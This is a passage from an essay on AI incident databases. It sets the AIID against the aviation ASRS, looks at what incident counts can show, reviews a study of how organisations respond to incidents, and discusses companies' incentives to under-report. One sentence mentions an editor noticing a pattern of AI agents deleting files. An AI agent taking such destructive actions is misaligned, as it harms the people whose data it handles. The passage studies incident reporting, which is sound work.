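The number of entries can also set a minimum for how many incidents occurred. According to doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a reprint of a Wikipedia article, the managers of the ASRS received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994, and regard that figure as a lower bound on how often it happened. Mengesha and colleagues treat AI incident databases in the same way. To be reliable, such a minimum should leave out duplicates, near misses, unproven allegations and harms that software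 has only estimated.

Databases also help people discover new kinds of failure, because an editor can notice a pattern after a handful of cases, as the AIID's editor did with agents that delete files. Statistical methods for tracking trends can't replace databases for this purpose, because an analyst must already know which harm to look for. Once a harm has become common, as sexual deepfakes have, Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and platform data instead.

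Finally, researchers can compare similar cases. Richards and colleagues did this with 962 AIID incidents and 4,743 reports downloaded in March 2025. They accepted that the database is not a representative record of AI harm and instead studied who responds after an incident. The AIID's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as official responses from the companies involved. On closer reading, only five met the AIID's own definition. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, parents, politicians and others, or remarks that journalists had obtained from the companies.

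Richards and colleagues found that incidents were less likely to have a tagged response when it was clear who was responsible. A single known organisation had both built and used the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or user made up 9.4 percent of the total and 29 percent of those with a response. Most of them involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in New Jersey, for example, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws because they had nobody to hold to account.

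They also compared two incidents involving Microsoft. When its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, the company published a blog post, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. They describe the evidence that organisations get better responses than individuals as tentative, which is fair because the two cases also differ in other ways.

We can make comparisons like these without knowing how many incidents are missing, but the two groups must have reached the database in similar ways, and that may not be true here. A deepfake with no known creator might make the news only because parents protested, whereas a Tesla crash makes the news without a protest. In that case, the database would exaggerate how often anonymous deepfakes provoke a response.

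### When the count becomes a target

A count becomes less reliable when someone gains from keeping it low. If one company's systems cause 100 harmful events and it discloses 80, while a competitor's cause 400 and it discloses 40, a ranking by disclosed incidents would rate the competitor as safer. If customers or regulators relied on that ranking, the easiest way for the first company to improve its position would be to put less effort into finding failures or to record them as ordinary bugs.

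McGregor tells companies' lawyers that incident reporting is the best way to show that their products are getting safer, but a company that publishes figures for that purpose has a reason to prefer low figures. He also calls for a blameless culture, which would reduce the temptation to hide failures.

The ASRS protects people who report. The FAA waives the penalty for unintentionally breaking its rules if the person reports the violation to NASA within ten days and has had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes names before adding a report to the database and destroys the original. These protections encourage reports, but they also prevent outsiders from using the database to rank airlines or punish pilots.

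Trout and colleagues recommend requiring companies to disclose severe AI incidents publicly and collecting the rest through a voluntary, anonymous system modelled on the ASRS. This would let the public hold companies to account for severe incidents without giving engineers a reason to hide minor ones. Someone would still need to check how companies classify incidents, because a company could avoid publicity by describing a severe incident as a minor one.
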